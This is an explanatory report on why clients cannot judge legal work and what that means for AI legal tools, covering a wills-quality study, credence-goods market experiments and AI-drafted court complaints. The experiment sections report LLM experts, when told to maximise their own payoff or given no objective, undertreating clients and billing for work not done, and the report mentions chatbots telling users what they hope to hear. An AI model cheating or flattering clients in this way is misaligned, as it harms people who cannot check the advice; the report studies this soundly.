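# Delegating legal work to AI when clients cannot judge the quality of the advice

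## Why clients cannot judge legal work

People hire lawyers to do work they could not do themselves, so they can seldom tell whether the lawyer did it well. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft letters, answer legal questions and review contracts, sometimes for lawyers and sometimes for people who have no lawyer. Whether a lawyer or an AI system does the work, the client has to act on advice whose quality she cannot judge.

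Suppose a dismissed warehouse worker claims £40,000, her employer offers £22,000 to settle, and her lawyer tells her to refuse. If a good lawyer wins 60% of cases like hers and a poor one wins 50%, a hearing is worth £24,000 on average with a good lawyer and £20,000 with a poor one, ignoring legal costs and any dislike of risk. She should therefore refuse the offer only if her lawyer is good. She does not know whether he is, and he is the only expert she can ask.

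### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods and services by when the buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a coat or a box of envelopes, before paying for it, but can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal or a haircut, only by using it. The economist Philip Nelson drew this distinction, and later writers added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs, many medical treatments and much legal work are credence goods.

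Most services combine search, experience and credence qualities. The dismissed worker can in principle compare lawyers' fees before she picks one, but the Competition and Markets Authority's *Legal services market study* (2016) of England and Wales cited research in which only 17% of providers published their prices online. She will soon find out whether her lawyer returns calls. The correctness of his advice about the £22,000 is a credence quality, and it is what she is paying for.

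The obvious reason clients cannot judge legal work is that they lack legal knowledge. They cannot tell whether their lawyer overlooked a stronger claim, because an argument that nobody made does not appear in the papers. Clients also have little practice in buying legal services. The Competition and Markets Authority pointed out that people do so rarely, often in a hurry or in distress, and do not always recognise that their problem is a legal one.

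Even if she knew more law, the client could not fully judge her lawyer's advice, because she never sees what would have happened if she had chosen differently. If she accepts a settlement offer, she will not learn what a judge would have awarded. If she refuses it and loses, she cannot find out whether another lawyer would have won. The result of a hearing also depends on the facts, the opponent and the judge, so it does not reliably show how skilled her lawyer was.

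### How little a win reveals

She learns little about her lawyer's quality from winning or losing. Suppose that before the hearing she thinks he is equally likely to be good or poor. At the win rates above, if 100 clients like her had good lawyers and 100 had poor ones, 60 of the first group and 50 of the second would win. Of the 110 winners, 60 would have good lawyers, so if she wins, the chance that hers is good rises from 50% to 60/110, or about 55%. If she loses, it falls to 40/90, or about 44%.

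Clients can learn more from repeated cases, but only slowly. Each win multiplies the odds that the lawyer is good by 60/50, or 1.2, and each loss multiplies them by 40/50, or 0.8. A client who sends the same lawyer ten such cases and wins six can be 55% sure the lawyer is good, the same as after a single win. With 60 wins in 100 cases, she could be 88% sure. To be 95% sure, she would need about 150 cases, won at the good lawyer's usual rate, which is far more dismissal cases than any one person will have.

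If anything, this arithmetic overstates how much the client can learn. It assumes that she knows both win rates and that the cases are alike, but a good lawyer may attract harder cases and so have a worse record. However, it applies to moderate differences in skill, and a win is stronger evidence when the difference is large. If good lawyers won 90% of these cases and hopeless ones 30%, one win would raise her confidence that her lawyer is good from 50% to 75%. She can also learn of some gross failures directly. If her lawyer misses the filing deadline, for example, she may well hear about it from the court. But she cannot detect the wide range of work that looks competent and is somewhat worse than it should have been.

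Some clients are much better placed. An insurer that defends hundreds of similar claims a year can build up the record that the dismissed worker lacks, and can take its business elsewhere if the results are poor. A company with in-house lawyers can have one of them read the draft, so it doesn't have to guess the quality of the work from the outcome. But the Competition and Markets Authority put businesses with up to ten employees in the same position as individuals, lacking both the experience and the information to choose well.

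### The wills that experts failed

A will is even harder for a client to judge than a lawsuit, because the client will be dead when it takes effect. Experts, however, can read and grade it. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, and three other bodies commissioned IFF Research to study the quality of ordinary people's wills. The study, *Understanding the consumer experience of will-writing services*, appeared in July 2011.

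IFF recruited 102 people from an online panel who were already thinking of making a will, and paid them to take part. Each bought a real will through a channel they chose and filled in a questionnaire about their family, property and wishes. A solicitor and a specialist will-writer then compared each will with the questionnaire to judge whether it was legally valid and at least passable in meeting the client's needs. Where the two disagreed, three more assessors read the will and the majority decided. Of the 101 wills assessed in time, 26 failed.

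| Where the client got the will | Wills assessed | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitor | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| Specialist will-writer | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| Bank, or group such as a trade union | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Paper pack, completed by the client | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Online service, completed by the client | 18 | 8 | 44% |

Most of the wills that failed were legally valid but poor in quality. Eight were legally invalid and 24 fell short on quality, including six that failed on both counts. One will left all the shares in a company to the client's 13-year-old son. Another client wanted his current partner to be able to stay in the house for up to two years, but also wanted the house to go outright to his ex-wife. Other wills made no provision for a beneficiary who died before the client did. Difficulty explains little of the failure rate, since 12 of the 49 wills for people with simple circumstances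 failed, compared with 14 of the 52 for people with complex ones. In many cases the assessors suspected that the drafter had pasted in clauses that did not belong.

IFF also surveyed 500 people who had bought a will in the previous year, a different group from those whose wills were assessed. Of these, 79% rated the quality of their will at eight or more out of ten. Among solicitors' customers, 84% did, and just 4% gave a score of five or less. IFF did not match individual satisfaction scores to the assessors' verdicts, so we don't know how the owners of the 26 failed wills felt about them. However, 71% of people who completed their own will were highly satisfied, while the assessors failed 11 of 26 self-completed wills. If the two groups were alike, at least one in eight people who completed their own will was highly satisfied with a will that an expert panel would have failed.

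The comments IFF collected show how people judged quality. One buyer of an online will thought it professional because "there is fancy scroll work and fonts." A customer of a will-writer complained that he wore no tie. These are sensible things to notice if one cannot assess a residuary gift (the clause that disposes of whatever the other clauses leave over), but they have little to do with whether the will works. The Legal Services Board (2012), in *Enhancing consumer protection, reducing regulatory restrictions*, likewise concluded that most buyers lack the knowledge to spot defects when they make the will, and that problems often surface only after their death.

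The study has weaknesses. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, objected that the worries about its members rested on limited evidence, as Legal Futures reported in *LSB "putting too much weight" on solicitors' poor score*. The objection has merit, because with nine failures in 41, the true failure rate for solicitors could plausibly be from about 12% to 37%. Even the gap between professionals and self-completers is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The assessors also worked from a questionnaire and did not hear the conversations between client and drafter. Nor does a failed grade mean that an inheritance was ruined. In *Summary of problems and analysis*, the Legal Services Board acknowledged that few wills fail probate, the court process that confirms a will, and that further work fixes most such problems.

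The 101 wills generated 301 individual ratings, which implies that the first two assessors disagreed about roughly a third of the wills. Experts therefore also disagree about some of what clients cannot see, and the same difficulty arises whenever outsiders review lawyers' files. But even if the true failure rate were half the measured one, about one will in eight would be inadequate, in a market where hardly any customers complained about quality.

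### What clients rely on instead

Since clients cannot judge legal work, they rely on licences, professional duties, liability, insurance and reputation. A licence shows that a lawyer met a regulator's standards of education and training before taking clients. Professional duties require lawyers to work with care, keep confidences and look after the client's interests. Lawyers who fail to use reasonable care and skill are liable for the harm, and insurance is meant to ensure that they can pay. New clients learn from a lawyer's reputation what earlier ones thought. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) write in *Credible, Not Always Correct* that citizens do not have to assess legal guidance themselves because licences and ethical duties back it.

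The system is supposed to work this way, and it probably prevents a good deal of harm, but it does not guarantee quality. The solicitors in the wills study had all four supports and still failed about as often as the specialist will-writers, who needed no licence. Reputation seems the weakest of the four for credence goods, because satisfied clients can base their recommendations only on what they were able to notice. Of the people in IFF's survey who went to a solicitor, 45% had used the firm before for something else and 20% chose it on the recommendation of a friend or relative.

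Clients also misjudge which protections they have. Will-writing stayed outside legal regulation, a decision the Legal Services Consumer Panel lamented in *No regulation of will-writing is sad news for consumers* (2013). Yet in a 2025 survey by the research firm IRN Legal Reports, publicised by the Law Society, 40% of consumers believed that every will-writing service is regulated. Economists have modelled how sellers treat customers who know so little.

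### Where AI enters

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs), such as the models behind ChatGPT. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and they can answer questions and draft documents. An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting which words should come next. This can produce a sound legal argument, but it can also produce a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a case, quotation or statute that does not exist, written as confidently as a real one. One common remedy is retrieval, in which the model looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The reader can then check the answer against those documents, although the model may still pick the wrong document or misstate the right one.

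A fabricated citation is among the easier defects for a client to find, since anyone with access to a legal database can search for the case. It is harder to check whether a real case supports the argument, and clients still cannot tell whether the draft left out a better argument. Fluent writing and a professional layout, which clients use to judge quality, were always weak evidence of it and now tell them nothing, because any LLM can produce both. Owens and colleagues, who studied Reddit users' accounts of taking legal advice from chatbots, argue that such advice persuades people mainly through its lawyer-like form and reassuring tone rather than its accuracy.

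How much this matters depends on who, if anyone, stands between the model and the client. Three arrangements cover most cases. In the first, AI alone, the dismissed worker pastes the employer's offer into a chatbot and acts on the reply. No licensed adviser has reviewed the reply, so she has to judge it herself. People who completed their own wills online in 2011 were in a similar position, with much cruder software.

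In the second arrangement, she hires a lawyer who uses an LLM to research the claim or draft the reply. He still holds the licence and bears the duties and the liability. She gains from this only if he catches the model's mistakes, and she cannot observe his checking, just as she could not observe his drafting.

The third is a regulated AI firm, a licensed business in which software does most of the work and the business answers for the result. In 2012, before LLMs, the Legal Services Board proposed that will-writing providers should answer for what they produce even when they use software to produce it. A regulated AI firm might handle thousands of dismissal claims with the same system, so a regulator could collect the 150 comparable results that an individual dismissed worker will never have.

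## What sellers do when buyers cannot see quality

A lawyer whose client cannot judge his work can take advantage of her in three ways. He can do less than her case needs (undertreatment), do more than it needs (overtreatment), or bill her for work he did not do (overcharging). Economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni named such services credence goods in 1973, and in 2006 Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer set out the now-standard model of how experts sell them.

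The Göttingen economist Alexander Erlei applied that model to AI in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025). He worked out its predictions for a small market with simple numbers, then ran the market with people and with LLMs. The market has no lawyers, but it translates easily into law.

### A letter or full preparation

Suppose four lawyers compete for four dismissed workers. Half of such workers have a small problem, where the employer will pay after receiving a template letter from a lawyer. The other half have a big problem, where the employer will fight and the worker will get the money only if the lawyer fully prepares the case, with documents, witnesses and a calculation of losses. The lawyer can tell at once which kind of case he has, but the client knows only that the two are equally likely.

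A client gains 10 if the problem is solved and nothing otherwise. The letter costs the lawyer 2. Full preparation costs him 6 and solves both small and big problems. Each lawyer posts a whole-number price for each service, and a client who hires him pays even if he fails. A client who hires nobody keeps 1.6. If every client got the right service, each case would produce 10 at an average cost of 4, for an average gain of 6 per case and a total of 24 for the whole market.

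With no safeguard, a lawyer who cares only about money sends everyone the letter and bills everyone for full preparation. Clients expect this. Each expects to win 10 half the time and always pay the higher price, p, so hiring him is worth 5 − p to her. At a price of 4 she expects 1, and would rather keep her 1.6. At a price of 3 she expects 2, and hires him. He earns 1 at that price and would earn nothing at 2, so 3 is the only price at which both gain. The clients make 2 each and the lawyers 1 each, for a total of 12. The market loses the other 12 because nobody prepares the difficult cases. Promising better work for more money would not help, since clients have no reason to believe the promise.

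The first safeguard is verifiability: the client can see which service the lawyer performed, though not whether it was the right one. He can no longer send a letter and bill for full preparation. His choice of service then depends on his mark-ups, the differences between his prices and his costs. If full preparation has the larger mark-up, he prepares every case fully, and the best offer a client can get is a price of 7, which leaves her 3. If the letter has the larger mark-up, he sends everyone the letter, and a client who pays 3 gains 2 on average. But if he charges 3 for the letter and 7 for full preparation, he makes 1 either way, and an expert who gains nothing by choosing the wrong service is assumed to be honest in this model. The client always has her problem solved, pays 5 on average and keeps 5. Clients who understand this go only to lawyers with equal mark-ups, and other lawyers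 lose their business.

The second safeguard is liability, which requires the lawyer to solve the client's problem and so rules out undertreatment. He still bills everyone for full preparation, including clients who needed only a letter, so clients look only at the higher price. Competition pushes that price down to 5, for a solution worth 10 to the client. The lawyer then loses 1 on each big problem and makes 3 on each small one, for an average profit of 1.

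| Safeguard | Price of full preparation | What the lawyer does | Client expects | Lawyer earns | Market total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Sends the letter, bills for full preparation | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 7 (letter: 3) | Performs and bills the right service | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | 5 | Solves the problem, always bills for full preparation | 5 | 1 | 24 |

Both safeguards double the total, but verifiability requires much more of clients and lawyers. Clients have to compare mark-ups, which means knowing the lawyer's costs, and the lawyer has to be honest whenever honesty costs him nothing. Liability requires neither, but someone must be able to tell that a problem is still unsolved and make the lawyer fix it.

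### People and LLMs in the same market

Erlei ran four versions of this market: LLMs on both sides, people on both sides, human clients with LLM experts, and human experts who could hand their decisions to an LLM. The instructions used the neutral labels "Player A" and "Player B". The LLM was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the version Anthropic released in October 2024. He had also tried GPT-4o, several Llama models and Claude Opus, but they had trouble following the rules.

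He simulated 480 markets with LLMs as both experts and clients. He varied the safeguard and the objective in the experts' instructions, which was their own payoff, fairness, the joint payoff of expert and client, or none. Every client hired an expert under liability, but none did in the 320 markets without it. Price was one reason, since with no safeguard the experts instructed to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 8, and a client who expects undertreatment loses 3 on average at a price of 8. Clients were also mostly right to expect undertreatment, because experts with a selfish objective, or none, chose the cheap service and overcharged where they could. Experts with the joint-payoff objective would have treated clients honestly, but clients avoided them too because they could not see the objective.

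People did better in an experiment by Erlei, who recruited about 300 experts and 305 clients from an American online panel and paid them according to their results. With no safeguard, 66% of clients hired an expert, although the most common prices, 4 and 8, should have deterred any client who expected to be cheated. Hiring was fairly safe, because only about 30% of experts planned to cheat any of their four possible clients. Liability raised the hiring rate to 78%, but verifiability did not raise it.

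In the third version, about 600 human clients dealt with LLM experts that were instructed to maximise the expert's payoff. Efficiency in the table below is the market's total income as a share of its maximum possible income. The third row shows the LLM without extra data about earlier markets. The last row follows from the hiring rates, since clients keep 6.4 of a possible 24 if they all stay out of the market.

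| Market | No safeguard | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Human experts, human clients | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| LLM experts, human clients | 37% | 39% | 84% |
| LLM experts, LLM clients | 27% | 27% | 100% |

Human clients were warier of the LLM. With no safeguard, between 44% and 50% of them hired one, depending on what data it had. Compared with the all-human market, the clients in each group of four together earned between 4.5 and 8.9 less, while the experts earned between 1.2 and 6.0 more. An expert therefore has a reason to use a selfish LLM even though the market as a whole shrinks. Under liability, clients hired the LLM as often as they hired human experts and the market was just as efficient, but the experts still took a larger share in two of the three data conditions.

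Equal mark-ups remove the reason to cheat, and most people then treat the client properly, but software with no instruction to care about the client may not. When Erlei gave the LLM 300 records of human trading, it set prices of 4 and 8 under verifiability, which carry equal mark-ups. Human clients hired it as often as they hired people, but it gave every client the basic service, although this earned its owner nothing extra.

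The experiments have limits. The stakes were small, each pair met once, and around 60% of would-be participants failed the comprehension questions and could not take part. The clients who remained probably understood the market much better than the dismissed worker understands hers.

### Showing clients what the system is for

Human experts cannot prove their motives, but if they delegate to an LLM, they can in principle show clients its written instructions. The fourth version of Erlei's experiment tested whether this helps. Experts could delegate their prices and treatment decisions to the LLM. In one condition, the LLM's objective was always the expert's own payoff. In another, the expert chose from the same four objectives as before. A large majority of experts delegated, and letting them choose the objective raised the share by six to nine percentage points. When they had that choice,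 a small majority of those who delegated picked fairness or the joint payoff over their own payoff.

He then placed 610 new clients in these markets and told some of them the LLM's objective. Where experts had chosen the objective and no safeguard applied, disclosure raised efficiency from 52% to 74%. The share of clients who went to a selfish LLM fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who went to one with the joint-payoff objective rose from 20% to 58%. Human experts who had not delegated also lost clients. Disclosure raised efficiency by a similar amount under verifiability, from 52% to 72%, but made no significant difference under liability.

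When Erlei kept the objective hidden, the gain disappeared. When every LLM was selfish, disclosure barely changed efficiency (51% hidden, 52% disclosed). It cut the hiring rate from 70% to 56%, which protected some clients from bad treatment but gave them no better LLM to hire. So disclosure works through competition, and only if some sellers have a better objective to disclose.

The case for disclosing an LLM's objective to legal clients is that it costs little and nobody has to judge the advice itself. The main objection is that the disclosed objective was always true in the experiment, whereas real sellers would all claim to put the client first. Erlei accepts that without regulation clients would dismiss such claims as empty. Sellers can also have a motive to stay silent, depending on what else clients can observe. With no safeguard, experts earned most from a selfish LLM whose objective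 clients could not see, averaging 1.9 each against 1.5 with a chosen and disclosed objective. Under verifiability, the averages were 0.9 and 1.5.

A real system's objective is also harder to identify. In the experiment, one sentence in the instructions made the difference between cheating and honest treatment. A commercial legal assistant's behaviour also depends on its training, on much longer instructions and on which documents it can search. An inspector who confirmed that the instructions contain a sentence about serving the client would still have to test whether the advice follows it.

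### Whether newer models behave differently

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the all-LLM market with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. They simulated 600 one-off markets, then others in which the same experts and clients met for 16 rounds.

The experts were no more honest in the one-off markets. GPT-5.1 experts with a selfish objective or no objective again planned to cheat whenever they could, and instructions to value fairness or the joint payoff eliminated nearly all of this cheating. But the clients behaved differently, and with no safeguard they hired only the joint-payoff experts, whose prices barely covered their costs. Under verifiability, they did roughly the opposite of what the theory recommends. They all hired experts with no stated objective who charged 4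 and 7, mark-ups of 2 and 1 that reward undertreatment, and they all refused selfish experts who charged 5 and 9, which are equal mark-ups. The clients apparently looked at how low the prices were and ignored the incentives they created. Liability again brought every client into the market.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most clients entered the market, but the cheating continued. Selfish experts undertreated practically every client with a big problem, whether or not clients could recognise them from earlier rounds. Experts with no stated objective undertreated close to 100% of these clients when they were anonymous and 87% when clients could recognise them. Clients kept returning to low-priced experts who had failed them, so reputation had little effect.

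Erlei and Meub also report incomes, but these are harder to interpret and less safe as evidence than the cheating rates. If half of all problems are big and every client gets the basic service, the market can earn at most 12 a round. They report about 15 for anonymous selfish experts, which suggests that small problems came up more often than planned. Some of the income differences between conditions may therefore be due to chance.

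They compare their results with a 2011 laboratory study by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, in which people took part in the same repeated market. The human experts undertreated 73% of clients with big problems when they were anonymous and there were no safeguards. That is far more cheating than in Erlei's online sample, and it weakens any general claim that people are honest where LLMs are not. Human honesty in these markets varies a lot with the setting, and the LLMs' honesty in both studies depended mostly on their instructions.

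The newer model's results do not suggest that greater capability makes an LLM more honest as a seller or harder to cheat as a buyer. Two models from different developers cannot show a trend, though, and developers have since released stronger ones. The finding matters to a dismissed worker who is considering asking a chatbot to choose her lawyer or to check another chatbot's offer.

### Experts who avoid the tool

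The experts described so far know exactly what the client needs. In practice, experts differ in skill, and using a tool that improves their diagnoses may make them look as if they need the help. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) tests whether good experts avoid such tools for this reason.

Three hundred people played 25 rounds in groups of three experts and three clients. In each group, one expert diagnosed problems correctly 75% of the time and the other two 50% of the time. Clients could recognise each expert but could not see how skilled each one was. After ten rounds, experts in half the groups could pay to raise their own accuracy to 90%. In the other half, they could rent an algorithm that allowed the same accuracy if they used it properly. Clients saw which experts had paid, and they covered the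 cost through higher prices.

Skilled and unskilled experts bought the improvement in their own accuracy about equally often, but unskilled experts rented the algorithm in 73% of rounds and skilled experts in 45%. Overall demand was 64% in both halves, so the experts did not dislike algorithms as such. Skilled experts seem to have gone without the algorithm in order to stand out. Only 25 skilled experts were in the algorithm groups, but a second experiment largely replicated the result. The gap vanished when only one round remained and there was no reputation left to build. It was driven by experts who believed that clients take the algorithm as a sign of low skill.

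With these numbers, it did little harm when skilled experts didn't use the algorithm. A client of an honest skilled expert could expect about 57 coins either way, because the algorithm's benefit roughly equalled its cost. A client of an honest unskilled expert could expect 57 coins with the algorithm but only 40 without it, so the harm comes when unskilled experts avoid it to pass for skilled ones.

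Lawyers might react the same way to a rule requiring them to tell clients when they use AI. If clients take AI use as a sign of weakness, some good lawyers will stop using it or use it without saying so, and some poor ones will copy them. A lawyer can also hide the use of an LLM far more easily than the experts in this experiment could. Clients may see a lawyer's disclosure of AI use as an admission of weakness, whereas disclosure of an AI system's objective gave Erlei's clients a reason to hire.

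### How well the model fits legal work

Erlei's model differs most from a law office in diagnosis, which is free and always right in the model. A real lawyer may need hours of reading to find out whether an employer will fight, and may still be wrong, so much bad service comes from honest mistakes.

With the model's numbers, an honest lawyer with equal mark-ups charges 3 and 7, and his client's expected gain depends on how often he diagnoses correctly. She expects to gain 5 if he is always right, 3.75 if he is right 75% of the time, and 2.5 if he is right half of the time. The last figure is hardly better than the 2 she would get from a cheat in the market with no safeguard. A lawyer who fully prepared every case for 7 would leave her with 3. So when diagnosis is right less than 60% of the time, she is better off with a lawyer who overtreats everybody. Such a lawyer may be padding the bill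 or responding sensibly to uncertainty, and a client cannot tell which.

Improving the diagnosis may therefore help clients as much as preventing fraud. This is one of the better arguments for AI in legal work, provided the AI's diagnosis is more accurate. Disclosure can also achieve only a limited amount, because even an LLM with the best objectives can miss the stronger claim.

Liability is the safeguard that worked in every experiment, but the experiments made it perfect by making it impossible for an expert to leave a problem unsolved. No lawyer can promise to win, so the law requires reasonable care instead, and someone has to notice when it is missing. In the model, a lawyer who sends a letter in a difficult case saves 4. If he must pay the client 10 when she finds out, cheating is still profitable unless the chance of discovery is at least 40%. If he has only 5 to pay with, the chance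 must be at least 80%. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on liability in markets for expert services, draws on older work to make the same point: when a provider's assets are less than the harm, liability is effectively limited to those assets, whatever a court awards. Since clients rarely discover bad legal work, real malpractice liability is probably much weaker than the version Erlei tested.

LLMs also change the lawyer's costs. If software cut the cost of full preparation from 6 to 3, a lawyer would save only 1 by sending the letter, so he would have much less reason to undertreat. But software can also produce a thick file that looks like full preparation, which weakens verifiability. Checking that file still takes a lawyer's costly time, and the client cannot see whether he has done it.

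A free chatbot fits the model least well. It charges the dismissed worker nothing, so it cannot overcharge her, and it earns no fee by recommending unnecessary work. A lawyer who bills by the hour gains from extra work, and one on a fixed fee gains from doing less. The chatbot's owner still has commercial interests. Long, careful answers cost the owner more in computing than short ones, and users who like the answers come back, which may favour the reassuring tone that Owens and colleagues found persuasive. The owner might also earn money by referring users to particular law firms.

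None of the experiments measured those interests. The LLM acted as a seller with a fee at stake, and in many of the markets it was instructed to earn as much as possible. The results show that the same model can treat clients honestly or badly depending on a line of instructions the client never sees, but they are not evidence that consumer chatbots cheat people who ask them for legal advice.

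## The arguments for and against letting AI do legal work

Even a chatbot with no reason to cheat may give worse advice than a good lawyer. But the main argument for letting AI do legal work is that it could advise many people who would not otherwise see a good lawyer, or any lawyer.

### The people who have no lawyer

Low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which distributes federal money to legal aid organisations, estimated this figure in *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), using a 2021 survey of about 5,000 adults. Of those who had not sought help with a problem, 46% gave cost as a reason, and 53% of low-income Americans doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford. There seems to be no newer figure, since LSC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* repeats the 92%. It adds that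 the organisations LSC funds turn away close to two million eligible applicants. In England and Wales, a 2012 Act removed legal aid from many housing, welfare and family cases, and Owens and colleagues describe "advice deserts" where no provider of legal aid remains.

If the alternative is no help, AI doesn't have to match a good lawyer to be worth using. OpenAI has made this argument in court, defending ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice", according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). For example, Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none would take the cases, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. They have since partly defeated one university's attempt to have a suit thrown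 out, as Law360 Pulse reported in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

One objection is that bad advice can be worse than none. It may lead someone to turn down a fair settlement or run up costs in a hopeless case, when without advice they might have left the problem alone. The 92% figure also combines people who had no help with people who had too little, so it does not show how many would be choosing between AI and nothing. There is also little evidence that legal technology for the public helps the people who use it, according to Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*.

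### What cheap help is worth

Cheaper help also makes smaller claims worth bringing. Suppose a customer refuses to pay a decorator's £7,000 bill. The decorator can pay £400 for software that drafts her claim or £4,000 for a lawyer. If losing costs her nothing more, she breaks even with the software at a 6% chance of winning (400/7,000) and with the lawyer at 57% (4,000/7,000).

If she must also pay £3,000 towards the customer's costs when she loses, the difference between winning and losing is £10,000. She now needs a 34% chance of winning (3,400/10,000) to break even with the software, and a 70% chance with the lawyer.

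| Extra cost of losing | Software at £400 | Lawyer at £4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 57% |
| £3,000 | 34% | 70% |

A lawyer should win more often, but the difference has to be large to justify his fee. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the choice between hiring a lawyer, representing oneself and dropping the claim. With the decorator's numbers, the lawyer is worth his extra £3,600 only if he raises her chance of winning by more than 51 percentage points, or 36 points if losing costs £3,000. In their model, cheaper drafting attracts some people who would have hired a lawyer and others who would have dropped the claim. They also count the client's own effort as a cost. If the decorator spends 20 hours on her case and values her time at £20 an hour, the lower of the software's two break-even chances doubles to 11%.

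She has to decide whether to sue without knowing her chance of winning. Suppose half of such claims are strong, with a 60% chance of winning, and half are weak, with a 10% chance. If losing costs £3,000, suing with the software gains her £2,600 on average with a strong claim and loses her £2,400 on average with a weak one. If she cannot tell which she has, suing is worth only £100 on average. A reliable opinion would let her drop a weak claim, and would be worth up to £1,200, three times the price of the software. If the software rates every claim as strong, she gets help with drafting but no reliable opinion on whether to sue.

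AI may encourage clients to pursue weak claims. Law360 notes that chatbots often answer a leading question the way the user hopes, whereas Angela Tripp of LSC told the publication that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people what they cannot do. The cost argument for using AI is therefore much stronger when losing would cost the client little, or when she already knows that her claim is good.

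### Mistakes by lawyers and by software

Defenders of AI also point out that lawyers make mistakes. Expert assessors failed nine of the 41 solicitors' wills in the IFF study, and well-resourced law firms have filed AI-fabricated citations in court. But Brad Wendel, who teaches legal ethics at Cornell, warned in Law360 that courts may start to excuse everyone's false citations because big firms file them too.

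Lawyers' mistakes are an argument for using AI only if AI makes fewer on the same work. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 evaluation that used a benchmark of complex legal work created by Harvey, a legal AI company. The leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. A full pass is a strict standard, and the result means little without lawyers' scores on the same tasks. Document review for court cases allows fairer comparisons because experts can count what each reviewer missed.

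A better argument is that software is easier to test than solicitors. A tester can give it 1,000 files for which experts have already agreed on the right answers. If it fails 50, its estimated failure rate on such files is 5%, plus or minus about 1.5 percentage points. No solicitor would draft 1,000 wills for a test, and IFF's small sample of solicitors' wills allowed only a much rougher estimate.

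The test result holds only for the version of the software and the kind of client tested. *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, warns that accuracy on past data does not show how well a system will decide in a new setting. A review of the book, *Legal Ethics of AI Snake Oil*, applies the warning to law, where a tool built for one group of clients may serve another badly. The provider would have to repeat the test whenever the model or its users changed.

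AI can also repeat one mistake across many clients. If 1,000 dismissed workers each have a different lawyer, and each lawyer has a 5% chance of getting the filing deadline wrong, about 50 workers will get the wrong date, and more than 75 would be very unusual. If all 1,000 instead use one AI system with a 5% chance of relying on an out-of-date deadline, the average is still 50, but in practice either nobody gets the wrong date or everybody does. An insurer that can pay 50 claims a year might not survive 1,000 at once.

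However, a shared mistake is easier to correct. Once a provider discovers that it gave the wrong deadline, it can search its files and warn every client who still has time to file. If 50 lawyers made the same mistake independently, each case would have to be discovered separately. Lawyers also copy mistakes, which the assessors suspected had happened when they found clauses in wills that did not belong there. The danger of a repeated mistake depends on how soon someone notices it and whether the harm can be undone, which is often impossible after a missed deadline.

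### AI-written complaints in American federal courts

The first large body of evidence on what people do when AI makes legal drafting cheap comes from US federal courts. AI-flagged writing appeared in over 18% of a sample that includes complaints written by lawyers. Kalish, citing two recent studies, reports this figure as the share for self-represented litigants' filings, which is not quite right.

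Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran 1,600 civil complaints, 200 chosen at random from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, so false positives seem to be rare. It flagged 1% of complaints in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints per year, the 2026 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%. Lawyers, journalists and researchers supply most of the documents in the archive the complaints came from, so it has few complaints from self-represented litigants. If those litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the share of AI-generated complaints among them is higher than these figures.

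*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looks for signs of AI writing in 12,842 complaints from 2018 to 2025, all filed by people without lawyers. The complaints came from civil rights cases and a broad group of other claims under federal statutes. The test flagged complaints based on sentences of similar length, words that LLMs overuse and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of earlier complaints that the test flagged. This left 13.9% of the complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3% of those on standard court forms. The first figure was 15.4% with a looser threshold and 10.3% with a stricter one. Because the test only identifies a style of writing, it can't prove that any one litigant used AI. It also misses people who used AI only for research or light editing.

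Georgetown Law objects that nobody had benchmarked the detector Pangram on legal text, that detectors wrongly flag people who write English as a second language, and that they miss paraphrased AI text. The 800 early complaints are legal text, so they largely resolve the first objection. They are weaker evidence about second-language writers, because lawyers wrote so many of them. If detectors do miss paraphrased AI text, the true share of AI-written complaints is higher than the studies found.

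Neither study found that AI helps people win. The flagged complaints looked more legal, with about 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others. Among the free-form cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Of the same cases, 47.8% of the flagged ones and 39.0% of the others ended before the defendant had answered. Few cases reached a clear judgment for either side. Plaintiffs won about three of the 47 such cases with flagged complaints and 28 of the 333 with unflagged ones, too few to show a difference.

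These results do not show that AI made the complaints worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that people may bring weaker cases when drafting takes little effort, and that a chatbot that agrees with them may encourage them to do so. Many recent cases were also still open.

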